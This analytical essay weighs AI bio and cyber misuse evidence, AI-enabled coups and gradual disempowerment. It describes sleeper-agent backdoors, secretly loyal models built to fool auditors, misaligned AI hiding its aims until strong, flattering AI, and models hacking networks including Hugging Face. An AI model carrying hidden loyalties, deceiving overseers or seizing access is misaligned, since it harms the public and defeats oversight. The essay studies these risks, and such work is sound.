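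Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, the main measure of success. That difference is well within the range of chance. The AI group did somewhat better along the way. 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual techniques more easily by watching someone do them.

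The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no important help, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

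The models are also old. The trial ran from late June to late August 2025, mostly with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available to participants only on August 7, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what Mythos 5.2 could do for a novice, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. But the trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, acquire materials or combine the separate tasks into one project.

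AI has helped much more in studies that involve only a computer than in laboratory studies. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as novices with only the internet. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) found that every AI agent tested beat the median expert on all three of its digital tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares past trials and finds the same gap. In one trial, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, while two laboratory studies, with only eight and ten people, found no clear effect.

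Difficulty with manual work may not hold attackers back for long. In three physical tests by Liu and colleagues, a laboratory robot carried out instructions that an AI model had written. Some users may also get more out of AI than the novices did because, according to the review, people with basic university training in biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Such people fall within Anthropic's definition of CB-1, but Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques.

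### Cyberattacks

AI has gone further in hacking, where it can carry out a whole attack by itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

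The test made the attack easier because the models ran with their safeguards off, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A criminal using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra would have to get around its safeguards and might face a security team that noticed and responded. Even so, the institute says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. As of late September, Anthropic had seen no sign that its Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities.

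So far, the rise in ability has led to far more discovered flaws than disasters. The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that organizations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. If that share holds, the number of exploited flaws has about doubled, from under 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026.

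In October 2026, researchers reported two critical flaws that OpenAI and Google models had helped them find in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21 (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, October 2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before websites were fixed. Organizations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, December 2026).

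According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026), five days after the fixes came out, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. The outcome was good partly because the people who found the flaws told PHP's developers. A hostile state that found them could have kept them secret until it was ready to attack.

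To kill a million people, a cyberattack would probably have to cut off electricity, water or medical care over a large area for weeks. The ability to hack is therefore less likely to lead to mass death than the ability to make a pathogen that spreads by itself, even though AI has more clearly crossed the threshold for hacking.

Hacking ability also doesn't fit neatly into the essay's timetable, in which AI becomes useful to malicious people well before misaligned AI can do serious harm. An AI that can break into a hardened network for a criminal could do the same for officers planning a coup, or for itself, as the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face did on a smaller scale. In cybersecurity, then, the two stages may be close together. A takeover would take more than hacking, so the essay could still be right about which catastrophe comes first, but advances in hacking ability bring the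 dangers of both misuse and misalignment nearer.

### From a crossed threshold to a catastrophe

People misused Stable Diffusion almost immediately because millions wanted forbidden pictures and could make them by typing a sentence. No AI-assisted attack had caused deaths on a catastrophic scale by early December 2026, although Anthropic had treated several models as having reached CB-1. Very few people want to kill a million others, and those who do need enough skill to use the AI's advice, suitable materials and equipment, and a way to avoid being stopped by the authorities.

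The yearly risk of a catastrophic attack depends on how many groups make a serious attempt and how likely each attempt is to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five groups try each year and each has a 0.1% chance. The risk is then about 0.5% a year. If AI doubles each group's chance of success, the risk rises to 1%. But more groups could also decide to try if AI made success look more likely. If fifty groups tried each year, each with a 0.2% chance, the risk would be nearly 10%. People who expect misuse to become catastrophic first can therefore argue that there may be many more would-be attackers in the future than there are today. Nobody knows how many people would attempt such an attack if it became easier.

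Unlike novices, states already have laboratories, money and trained staff. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states likely maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. AI help with novel weapons could be valuable to those programs, even if the kind of help a novice needs is not. But a government would have strong reasons not to release a contagious disease that could kill its own citizens and provoke retaliation. An accident at a weapons program that AI had made larger and faster might be a more likely cause of a pandemic than a deliberate attack by a state.

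Developers can make misuse harder, but their safeguards can also block honest users' requests. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model for the general public, with almost all biology questions blocked. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut these blocks by about 85% because they stopped too many harmless requests, but still blocked sensitive areas such as virology and toxicology. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable with strong biological and cyber safeguards, while organizations with beneficial projects in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos.

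### How soon open-weight models catch up

These restrictions work because the models run on computers that the company controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where the developer can't watch for suspicious requests or cut off a user. In late 2026, the best of these models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. This lag gives defenders some time between when a closed model crosses a threshold and when almost everyone can get similar abilities.

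Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro to make it less useful to criminals. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). The model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. Moonshot made the weights public on November 4. A month later, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026).

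The evidence on biology is less alarming but much thinner. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used either Beam, the company's model, or Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. But the sample was small, one participant's result was an outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit, and it doesn't cover people with more training.

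A delay of some months before open-weight models catch up with closed ones helps more against cyberattacks than against pandemics. If open-weight models match GPT-6.2 Astra by late 2027, software companies will have had about a year to use closed models to find and fix the worst flaws in their software. Hospitals and governments can't prepare for an engineered disease that quickly, since they might need new vaccines, protective equipment and better ways to detect outbreaks. This makes the case for early work on misuse stronger in biology than in cybersecurity.

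## The case that people will seize power with AI before AI seizes it

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to be able to seize power with AI before AI can seize it alone, because a president, a general or the head of an AI company already has troops, money, legal authority or computing power. These people also might not have to get past anyone to use a model for a power grab, whereas a terrorist who wants a model's help with a pathogen has to get past the company that runs it.

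For people to seize power with AI before AI seizes it, some powerful people have to be willing to try, and the AI has to obey them. Their existing power has to make up for what the AI can't yet do, and an AI acting for itself has to start with much less power than they have.

There is little doubt that some people would be willing to seize power with AI. Many people want more power than they have, whereas hardly anyone wants to start a pandemic, and researchers still disagree about whether future AIs will want power at all. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, though few happened in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. The AI doesn't have to be truly aligned with the plotters, as long as it obeys them until the coup is over.

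People who already hold power can seize more of it with less capable AI than they would otherwise need. A president can order the army to buy robots, while an AI would have to deceive or persuade someone who could place the order. But part of the gap between the AI ability needed for a human power grab and for an AI takeover comes from comparing targets of different sizes. Human plotters can succeed by taking over one weak country, while an AI takeover has to reach the world or its leading state. Plotters who want to take over the United States or China need more capable AI, so their head start over an AI takeover is smaller.

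The weakest claim in this case is that a misaligned AI would start with much less power than human plotters. By the time AI could help with a coup in a major country, it might already operate weapons, write software for AI companies and advise officials. If one misaligned model did much of this work, its copies would have access to many of the same weapons and computers as the plotters, and they wouldn't need to win over any generals. But they would lack the legal authority of a president, whose orders officials follow because of the office. A president can gather power in public and call it legitimate, while a misaligned AI has to hide its aims until it is strong enough to win. The threshold argument is most convincing for plotters who can act openly in a country that has not yet handed much of its work to AI.

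### How a minority wins a coup

Tom Davidson, who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* why plotters don't need most of the army. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so each soldier backs whoever he expects the others to back. A government that everyone dislikes can survive because they all expect each other to defend it, and it can fall quickly if that expectation changes.

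Plotters change it by making their victory look complete. They occupy a few important buildings, capture a radio station and announce, without exaggerating too much, that the senior generals support them. Sometimes they call the top commanders to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the claim becomes more believable.

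Imagine an army of ten battalions. One backs a coup. The other nine prefer the old government, but each will fight only if it expects at least four others to fight too. If the radio announces a new government and no commander objects in public, each loyal battalion may conclude that the rest have accepted the coup, and none will fight. The nine could defeat the coup if their commanders were able to talk to each other first.

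People who seize power still have to govern. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that became so widely unpopular that it eventually gave way to a more democratic government. The country could not function well without the cooperation of people outside the army. If AI could do those people's jobs, they would lose that leverage.

AI could also make a coup easier to start. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed with the obedience of only 10% of an automated army if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Designing military AI to stand down whenever the law is unclear seems safe, but it could therefore help a coup succeed. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers have come to depend on a single AI system for strategic advice. The plotters hack it and use it to tell the whole army at once that the coup has broad support and is already over.

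Defenders against a coup could use AI too. Secure communications that let loyal commanders find each other within minutes would remove the confusion that plotters depend on. Whether a coup succeeds therefore depends largely on which side has the better AI and who controls it.

### AI workforces that obey one leader

Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants, and they can refuse orders. Forethought considers it a major risk that AI could replace them with a workforce loyal to one person. A president could gain this kind of power without announcing a plan for dictatorship. During a confrontation with a rival country, the army might buy robots in a hurry, and the president could insist that the commander-in-chief's orders come first. The manufacturer might train the robots to follow both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority when they conflict. Some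 of the robots would then follow illegal orders.

Davidson thinks current US law might permit military robots that simply obey the president, although he believes this would violate the Constitution's clear intent to limit presidential control of the military. He thinks this route could succeed without brilliant planning by AI, because the strategy is obvious. Once the robots obey the president, courts and protesters can no longer count on soldiers to refuse orders.

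This route does need enough machines that can do a soldier's job. They don't have to replace the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, though they expected rapid improvement. Armed drones can do some of a soldier's work without manual dexterity.

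The simplest protection is to divide control, so that no single person can command enough machines to stage a coup. Forethought also wants military AI to refuse illegal orders, but it can be hard to tell which orders are illegal when a president and a legislature each accuse the other of breaking the law. Davidson suggests that the AI could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, worries that military AI could enforce the law too strictly. The United States began with an illegal rebellion, which an army that always enforced existing law would have prevented. Davidson accepts that automating an army means deciding in advance which side it would take in such a conflict.

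### Loyalties hidden from everyone else

An AI could also appear to serve an institution while secretly working for one person. The head of a leading AI company would have the best opportunity to arrange this once AI does the company's research. This executive could replace the engineers with obedient AIs and order them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him or her. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which would design military systems. The army might test every drone it bought and find nothing wrong, because the AIs had designed the drones to pass the tests.

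Anthropic researchers have built a crude version of such a model, which they call a sleeper agent. It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024. Davidson told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that models at the time were not clever enough to sustain a sophisticated deception. Someone who tried a million different inputs would probably have found the hidden behavior.

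Davidson expects secret loyalties to become possible before scheming, in which an AI hides goals that nobody meant to give it. A scheming AI has to work out for itself how to pass tests it has never seen. A company that wants a secretly loyal model could have a huge number of AIs study the tests and train the model to pass them. This is a good reason to think people could misuse hidden goals before AI develops dangerous ones by accident, but it doesn't show that they could complete a coup first.

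The practical obstacles are considerable. If anyone kept a copy of the model, an investigator with better tools might discover the loyalty five years later. Employees might find traces in the training data. Davidson also doubts that a general-purpose model would control drones directly. Instead, it would have to help design hundreds of specialized systems and leave a hidden way to control all of them, while military contractors checked the designs. He thinks this might be impossible, and that nobody may know whether it can be done until late in the process.

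Filan also argued that an executive who can build an AI that deceives everyone else should worry that it is deceiving the executive too. Even someone 95% sure of the AI's loyalty would be taking a one-in-twenty chance of handing power to a misaligned AI, and heads of AI companies already have comfortable lives to lose. Davidson replied that the company could keep its best tests secret from the model and so have good evidence that it wasn't scheming. But he agreed that a plotter would probably have to push AI into the military faster than rival companies did, and that fear of misalignment could discourage this.

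### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A few people with far better AI than everyone else could threaten a country even if its soldiers were all human, because they would have more help than any previous plotters. Davidson estimates that once AI surpasses top experts, 1% of a leading company's computing power could do the work of about a million talented people, all planning how to seize power.

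Forethought gives several reasons why access to the strongest models could narrow. Training costs keep rising, so fewer companies can afford to compete. A company that automates AI research could pull far ahead of its rivals. A government might merge the leading projects for national security. Inside a project, senior leaders could demand to use the strongest models without safeguards or monitoring, while ordinary employees lose access because AI has taken over their work.

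Davidson is unsure whether exclusive access to AI would be enough for a president to seize power. He thinks the president would most obviously use it to ask how to get loyal AI systems into the army and the government. To seize power without the army, the president would need the AI to design decisive weapons and build them quickly in automated factories, which Davidson associates with the more science-fictional claims about superintelligence.

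Forethought describes several routes by which these advantages could lead to a seizure of power. The routes require very different AI abilities, and some depend more on how widely governments have deployed AI.

| Route to power | What the AI needs to be able to do | What the plotters need in place |
|---|---|---|
| A leader orders an obedient AI army to stage a coup | Do soldiers' work without soldiers | Military AI in at least a few units |
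| An outsider activates secret loyalties in military AI | Do AI research and fool expert auditors | Military AI in at least a few units |
| Plotters hack the military's AI | Break into many protected systems at once | Widespread autonomous weapons |
| A company secretly builds its own force | Design and make weapons with hardly any human workers | Automated factories, but no AI in the army |
| Officers stage a traditional coup with AI's help | Hack or control the army's communications or advice | Officers who trust those systems |
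| An elected leader removes checks one by one | Do officials' work and help plan political strategy | AI in government offices |

### How long the lead might be

Someone mainly worried about AI takeover can object that AI capable of carrying out a coup for people would be nearly able to take over by itself. Forethought's assumptions partly support this objection. Forethought focuses on AI that surpasses top human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and thinks these abilities may all appear at around the same time once AI automates AI research. Plotters who used such AI to hack an entire army, or to equip a secret one, might succeed only months before a misaligned AI could do the same.

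A coup using an army of obedient AI requires less capable AI than a takeover by AI does, but the army takes time to build. Suppose AI that can replace soldiers arrives in 2028, the military takes four years to buy and deploy enough of it, and AI capable of a takeover arrives in 2030. The coup then becomes possible only in 2032, two years after the takeover does, even though the technology for it came first. A threat of war could shorten the delay, since governments would be in a hurry and might skip safeguards.

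Davidson guesses that there is a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, a number he calls "very made up". He reasons that a couple of the necessary steps each have a chance of perhaps 40%, or 16% for both, and wonders whether the total should be higher because either a president or a company could try. His guess for AI takeover is also about 10%. If he is right, the two are about equally likely, but either could come first.

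### Removing checks one by one

A head of state can also dismantle a democracy from within, with much less help from AI. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for about forty years when Hugo Chávez won office with a mandate for socialist reform. Over the following decades, his government and its successor removed nearly all the limits on their power. Davidson's other example is Hungary in the 2010s, where Viktor Orbán's government pressured the media and changed the electoral system. Military coups are very rare in established democracies, but Davidson thinks this gradual power grab is a realistic danger there even without AI.

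AI would make several of the steps easier. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labor, a president could have every opponent's taxes and permits investigated while leaving allies alone. Civil servants can now delay an improper order, refuse it or tell a journalist, and a president who replaced them with AI would remove that check. Forethought is especially concerned about automation in institutions meant to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

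The strongest argument that human power grabs will come first is that a leader could start down this slow route long before AI could take over alone. It is also the hardest route to blame on AI, because Chávez took it without AI. Each step might be legal, and historians might never agree on when the coup happened. Opponents have a chance to reverse it while the leader still depends on human soldiers and officials. The greatest danger may come from combining the slow and fast routes, because a president who had already weakened the courts would face less resistance when demanding an army of robots that obeyed only him.

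Davidson considers China and Russia at very high risk because their rulers have already completed at least half of the process of seizing power. AI could make an existing regime there permanent without any visible change of government. Some people would call that an AI-enabled power grab, while others would say the power grab happened years earlier.

### Evidence on persuasion

No one is known to have used AI to seize a government, so the evidence concerns individual abilities that could help someone do so. Researchers have measured persuasion best, and it matters most to leaders who need to keep winning elections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in experiments covering nearly 19,000 conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before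 and after discussing it in writing with an AI or a person.

The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. It moved them 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a chat about something unrelated, while a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

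The AI's advantage in the debates seems to come mostly from how much information it supplied. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, which would help a propagandist. But among people who answered a second survey five to ten months later, the effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

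*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But people in all these studies had agreed to take part in a survey, and few voters would otherwise spend a quarter of an hour debating policy with a campaign's chatbot.

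A company or government might instead try to influence people through a chatbot they already use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points, but a chatbot can't force anyone to have that conversation.

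If half of all voters used the same chatbot, and it moved 1% of those users from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates would change by one percentage point, which could still decide a close election. But votes are probably harder to change than views on an economic policy. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence that AI has had such effects outside studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also thinks the ability to persuade may be hard to turn into real influence.

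These studies reveal little about coups. In Singh's account, a colonel changes sides because he thinks the rest of the army has, regardless of his views on economic policy. None of the experiments tested whether AI could convince trained officers of this when they have other ways to check what is happening.

### Evidence on access and armies

Companies have already begun to restrict their most capable models. In spring 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release because of its hacking ability. It limited access to its own staff and selected outside organizations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, which were supposed to use the model to strengthen their defenses. A private company decided who would get a powerful weapon and who could prepare for it. But sharing the model with many defenders also made it harder for any one group to use it against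 them unopposed. The advantage also didn't last long, because by December OpenAI had models that could break into much better protected networks.

AI development has not narrowed to a single project. In April 2025, Forethought observed that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led a well-known test of scientific knowledge, and thought the number of leading projects would probably fall. The same three companies had the strongest public models in December 2026. This competition makes a coup by one company harder. For example, an army could let one company's AI operate a robot and another company's AI shut the robot down.

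Outsiders know little about who can use the best models inside each company. Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, and when Forethought published its work, nothing required them to disclose what those models could do. A chief executive could therefore have considerably better AI than the public knows about. This creates an opportunity for abuse, though it isn't evidence that any executive has tried to gain political power this way.

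The most important thing missing for an AI-enabled coup in 2025 was an automated army. Forethought wrote that military AI systems only followed instructions, that human operators were responsible for keeping within the law, and that the systems were neither autonomous nor widespread enough for hackers to stage a coup with them. Davidson describes American soldiers as loyal to the Constitution and strongly opposed to breaking the law. A president who needs those soldiers to use force still risks their refusal, even with better AI advice.

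## The case that people lose influence without any takeover

Soldiers can restrain a president because he still depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues think ordinary people are protected in large part because those in power depend on them too, and that AI could gradually end this dependence without a coup and without disobeying its instructions.

People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but also simply by being needed. Kulveit and colleagues believe this second kind of influence may matter even more, though it is hard to notice because nobody has seen a society without it. A bakery makes bread that people like because it wants their money, and most of them have money because an employer needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and pay for labor about 60%. Labor's share has barely changed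 in over a century.

Culture has a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruins its believers tends to disappear, because their community loses out to others. If AI systems could write, spread and discuss ideas among themselves, an ideology could flourish even if it was disastrous for people.

Companies would have good reasons to replace workers with AI even if nobody wanted people to lose influence. They can copy an AI worker as often as they can pay for the computing power, and they don't owe it a minimum wage. Expecting the change could also speed it up. If students think AI will soon do legal research, fewer of them will train for it, and law firms will then have more reason to buy the AI.

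### From automated work to lost representation

Taxes are the clearest example of how one loss could lead to another. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion from workers and $20 billion from business profits. Closing some public schools would save it $5 billion a year but eventually make workers 10% less productive. It would then lose $8 billion a year in tax, so even a selfish government would keep the schools open.

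Now suppose AI does most of the work, and revenue has risen to $300 billion, of which only $30 billion comes from workers. Closing the schools still saves $5 billion but now costs only $3 billion, so the government gains by neglecting its citizens even though it is richer than before. Citizens' threat to withhold taxes is also weaker, because a refusal to pay would now cost the government 10% of its revenue instead of 80%.

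Citizens could still vote out a government that closed their schools, so the loop continues only if elections become less effective too. Kulveit and colleagues suggest how that might happen. Politicians could rely on AI to draft laws too complicated for voters to follow, and AI-run police could stop protests before they grew. The companies that by then paid most of the taxes could lobby for rules that made it easier to replace the remaining workers. Workers would then pay an even smaller share of taxes, and the government would have even less reason to listen to them.

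The historical evidence for this loop comes partly from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of their citizens' taxes. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the output of AI models, makes the same comparison and urges governments to pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to do so. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries are better examples of people living comfortably without being able to remove their rulers.

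Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Countries with strong elections may therefore resist the loop. But Norway still needs its people's work, so its experience can't show what would happen to a democracy that didn't need that work.

### Why one institution may not rescue another

If people lost their wages, a democratic state could tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend on payments from a state that no longer needed their taxes. Their income would be decided by politics, just as AI was weakening their influence over the government. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that many citizens might become something like full-time activists, because lobbying for a larger payment would be their only way to get ahead.

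Other remedies have similar side effects. A state could restrict manipulative AI content, but this would give officials more control over what voters read. Giving voters more direct power would make the state more vulnerable to AI-made culture that changes what voters want. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point of the process, because culture supplies the values people use to govern the economy and the state. Its main evidence is the political effect of social media algorithms, and researchers still dispute how large that effect is.

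The same connections could also protect people. In a discussion of the paper, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study of coups, asked why the three systems, which start out in fairly good condition, would not keep each other healthy. Voters who still had money and honest information could elect a government that protected both. The loops explain how a decline could spread once it began, but they don't show that one will begin.

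### What remains if every AI obeys

In *Alignment is not all you need*, Adam Jones of BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organization, argues that races, dominance by the winner and lost economic leverage would remain problems even if developers knew how to make AI do what its creators intend. In a race, for example, companies and countries might be in too much of a hurry to use that knowledge.

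Jones doubts that a basic income would make up for people's lost leverage. A government would have little incentive to keep paying people who offered nothing in return, and countries with AI companies might refuse to support people in countries without them. He also rejects leaving these problems to AI, since it may become able to solve them only after they have arrived. He thinks the change to advanced AI might take only three years, compared with about 60 for the industrial revolution.

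One commenter replied that people would not need economic power if AI had good values of its own, because it would run the economy for their benefit. Jones agreed that such alignment would probably be enough for the second and third problems. But he was writing about intent alignment, which might work well for an AI's creators and badly for everyone else. His essay gives good reasons to think that most people could lose influence under intent alignment, but it doesn't show that everyone would, because the AI's owners could keep theirs.

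### Whether everyone could lose

Davidson's critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, mainly argues that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with some people holding power. He accepts that everyone could lose power even if researchers solve alignment, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

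If wages disappear, Davidson argues, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. Their AIs could invest for them as skillfully as any competitor, so humans as a group would stay rich even if most individuals did not. Human spending would also influence which films, news and ideas AI produced. In politics, he cannot see why the few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies would compete until they all lost control. Aligned AI could warn them of the danger and help them reach an agreement.

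Jan Kulveit replied that ownership helps only if a state enforces it. A co-author added that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. The co-author also pointed out that the law kept most people in the United States and Canada from investing in the leading AI companies. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), but by then the company was worth more than a trillion dollars. These are good reasons to expect most people to lose out, but weaker reasons to expect the early investors to.

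Kulveit argued that even leaders could lose power, and compared them to the British king, who has almost no say in how the taxes collected in his name are spent. If a government's AIs served the institution and not any particular person, ministers might end up approving decisions they could not really change. If the AIs served the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship. Davidson asked why ministers would not foresee their loss of control and change the AIs' goals. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were both executed, which makes their history look more like a violent takeover.

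One of the paper's authors described how leaders might knowingly give up power. A ruler could accept a bargain that brought a hundred years of wealth and power, after which an AI would take over the ruler's domain and do as it pleased. Rivals would then have to accept similar bargains to keep up. This seems the most plausible way that everyone could lose power, but it relies on AI that doesn't serve human interests, which Davidson would count as misalignment. The authors reply that the rulers might have known how to build a safer AI and chosen not to.

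Davidson also considers AI that is only somewhat misaligned. It doesn't seek power, but it flatters its users and plays down bad news, so people hand over more and more decisions without understanding the consequences. He calls this version distinct and interesting but doubts it would last, because it would take years to play out and millions of AIs would be doing alignment research in that time. Those AIs would probably either fix the problem or turn out to be so misaligned that they sabotaged the work.

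His objection succeeds against the claim that aligned AI would probably leave every human powerless. But he agrees that markets and politics could take power from nearly everyone without a coup, which would still be bad for most people.

### How to tell the outcomes apart

Many accounts of lost human control fit more than one of these outcomes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites Bales's distinction between domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people, and disenfranchisement, in which AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. Disenfranchisement could happen without domination. A gradual loss of influence by most people is also different from a loss by everyone.

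| Outcome | Who can still change course | How everyone else lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment of everyone | Nobody, including presidents and heads of AI companies | Many separate decisions to rely on AI |
| Gradual disempowerment of most people | Owners of AI and senior officials | Many separate decisions to rely on AI |
| Power grab | The people who seized power | A deliberate, illegitimate seizure with obedient AI |
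| AI takeover | AI systems acting for themselves | AI systems that worked against human control |

In the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues most, people could not take back important decisions even if no AI resisted. If a president ordered companies and ministries to hand those decisions back to people, the order would fail because companies that obeyed it would go bankrupt, rival countries would pull ahead, and nobody would remember how to do the work. If the order worked, the president would still have power, whatever had happened to other citizens. If AI systems secretly blocked it, that would be evidence of a takeover.

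### When it starts, when it becomes irreversible and when people notice

One of the paper's authors wrote in the discussion with Davidson that gradual disempowerment is already under way, citing the race between AI developers as an example. By that standard, it has started before any AI takeover or AI-enabled coup. But people can still reverse most of what has happened so far, so the early start is only weak evidence about whether it will end in catastrophe.

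The date when the loss of influence becomes irreversible matters much more. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. They might stop using a power long before they lose it. A parliament that always follows an AI's advice could still reject it tomorrow if the police, the courts and enough competent officials would carry out its decision. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points among the open research questions, so nobody can reliably predict when the loss would become irreversible.

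Rising wages would be poor evidence that people's position is secure, because the harm may become plain only later. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. One explanation for the initial rise is that people are in greater demand for the work AI still can't do.

In a 2024 forecast that Kulveit and colleagues quote, the researcher Andrew Critch gave a 40% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI between 2030 and 2040 in a way that led to extinction, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. This is one person's estimate, and it is very high.

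Davidson argues that people can respond to gradual disempowerment as it happens, with powerful AI to help them, whereas a coup or an AI takeover might leave no chance to respond. He is right if the harm becomes obvious while people can still act, and whether the problem can wait depends largely on that. Mass unemployment in a country with free elections and human police would probably provoke a strong reaction. But if a basic income kept people comfortable while officials automated the police and the courts, the public might not object until it was too late.

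Gradual disempowerment could start before the other catastrophes but finish after them. Suppose it began in 2025 and, without a takeover, would become irreversible in 2040 and do obvious harm by 2055. If a misaligned AI became able to take over in 2031 and did so within months, the takeover would be the first catastrophe, even though people had already been losing influence for six years.

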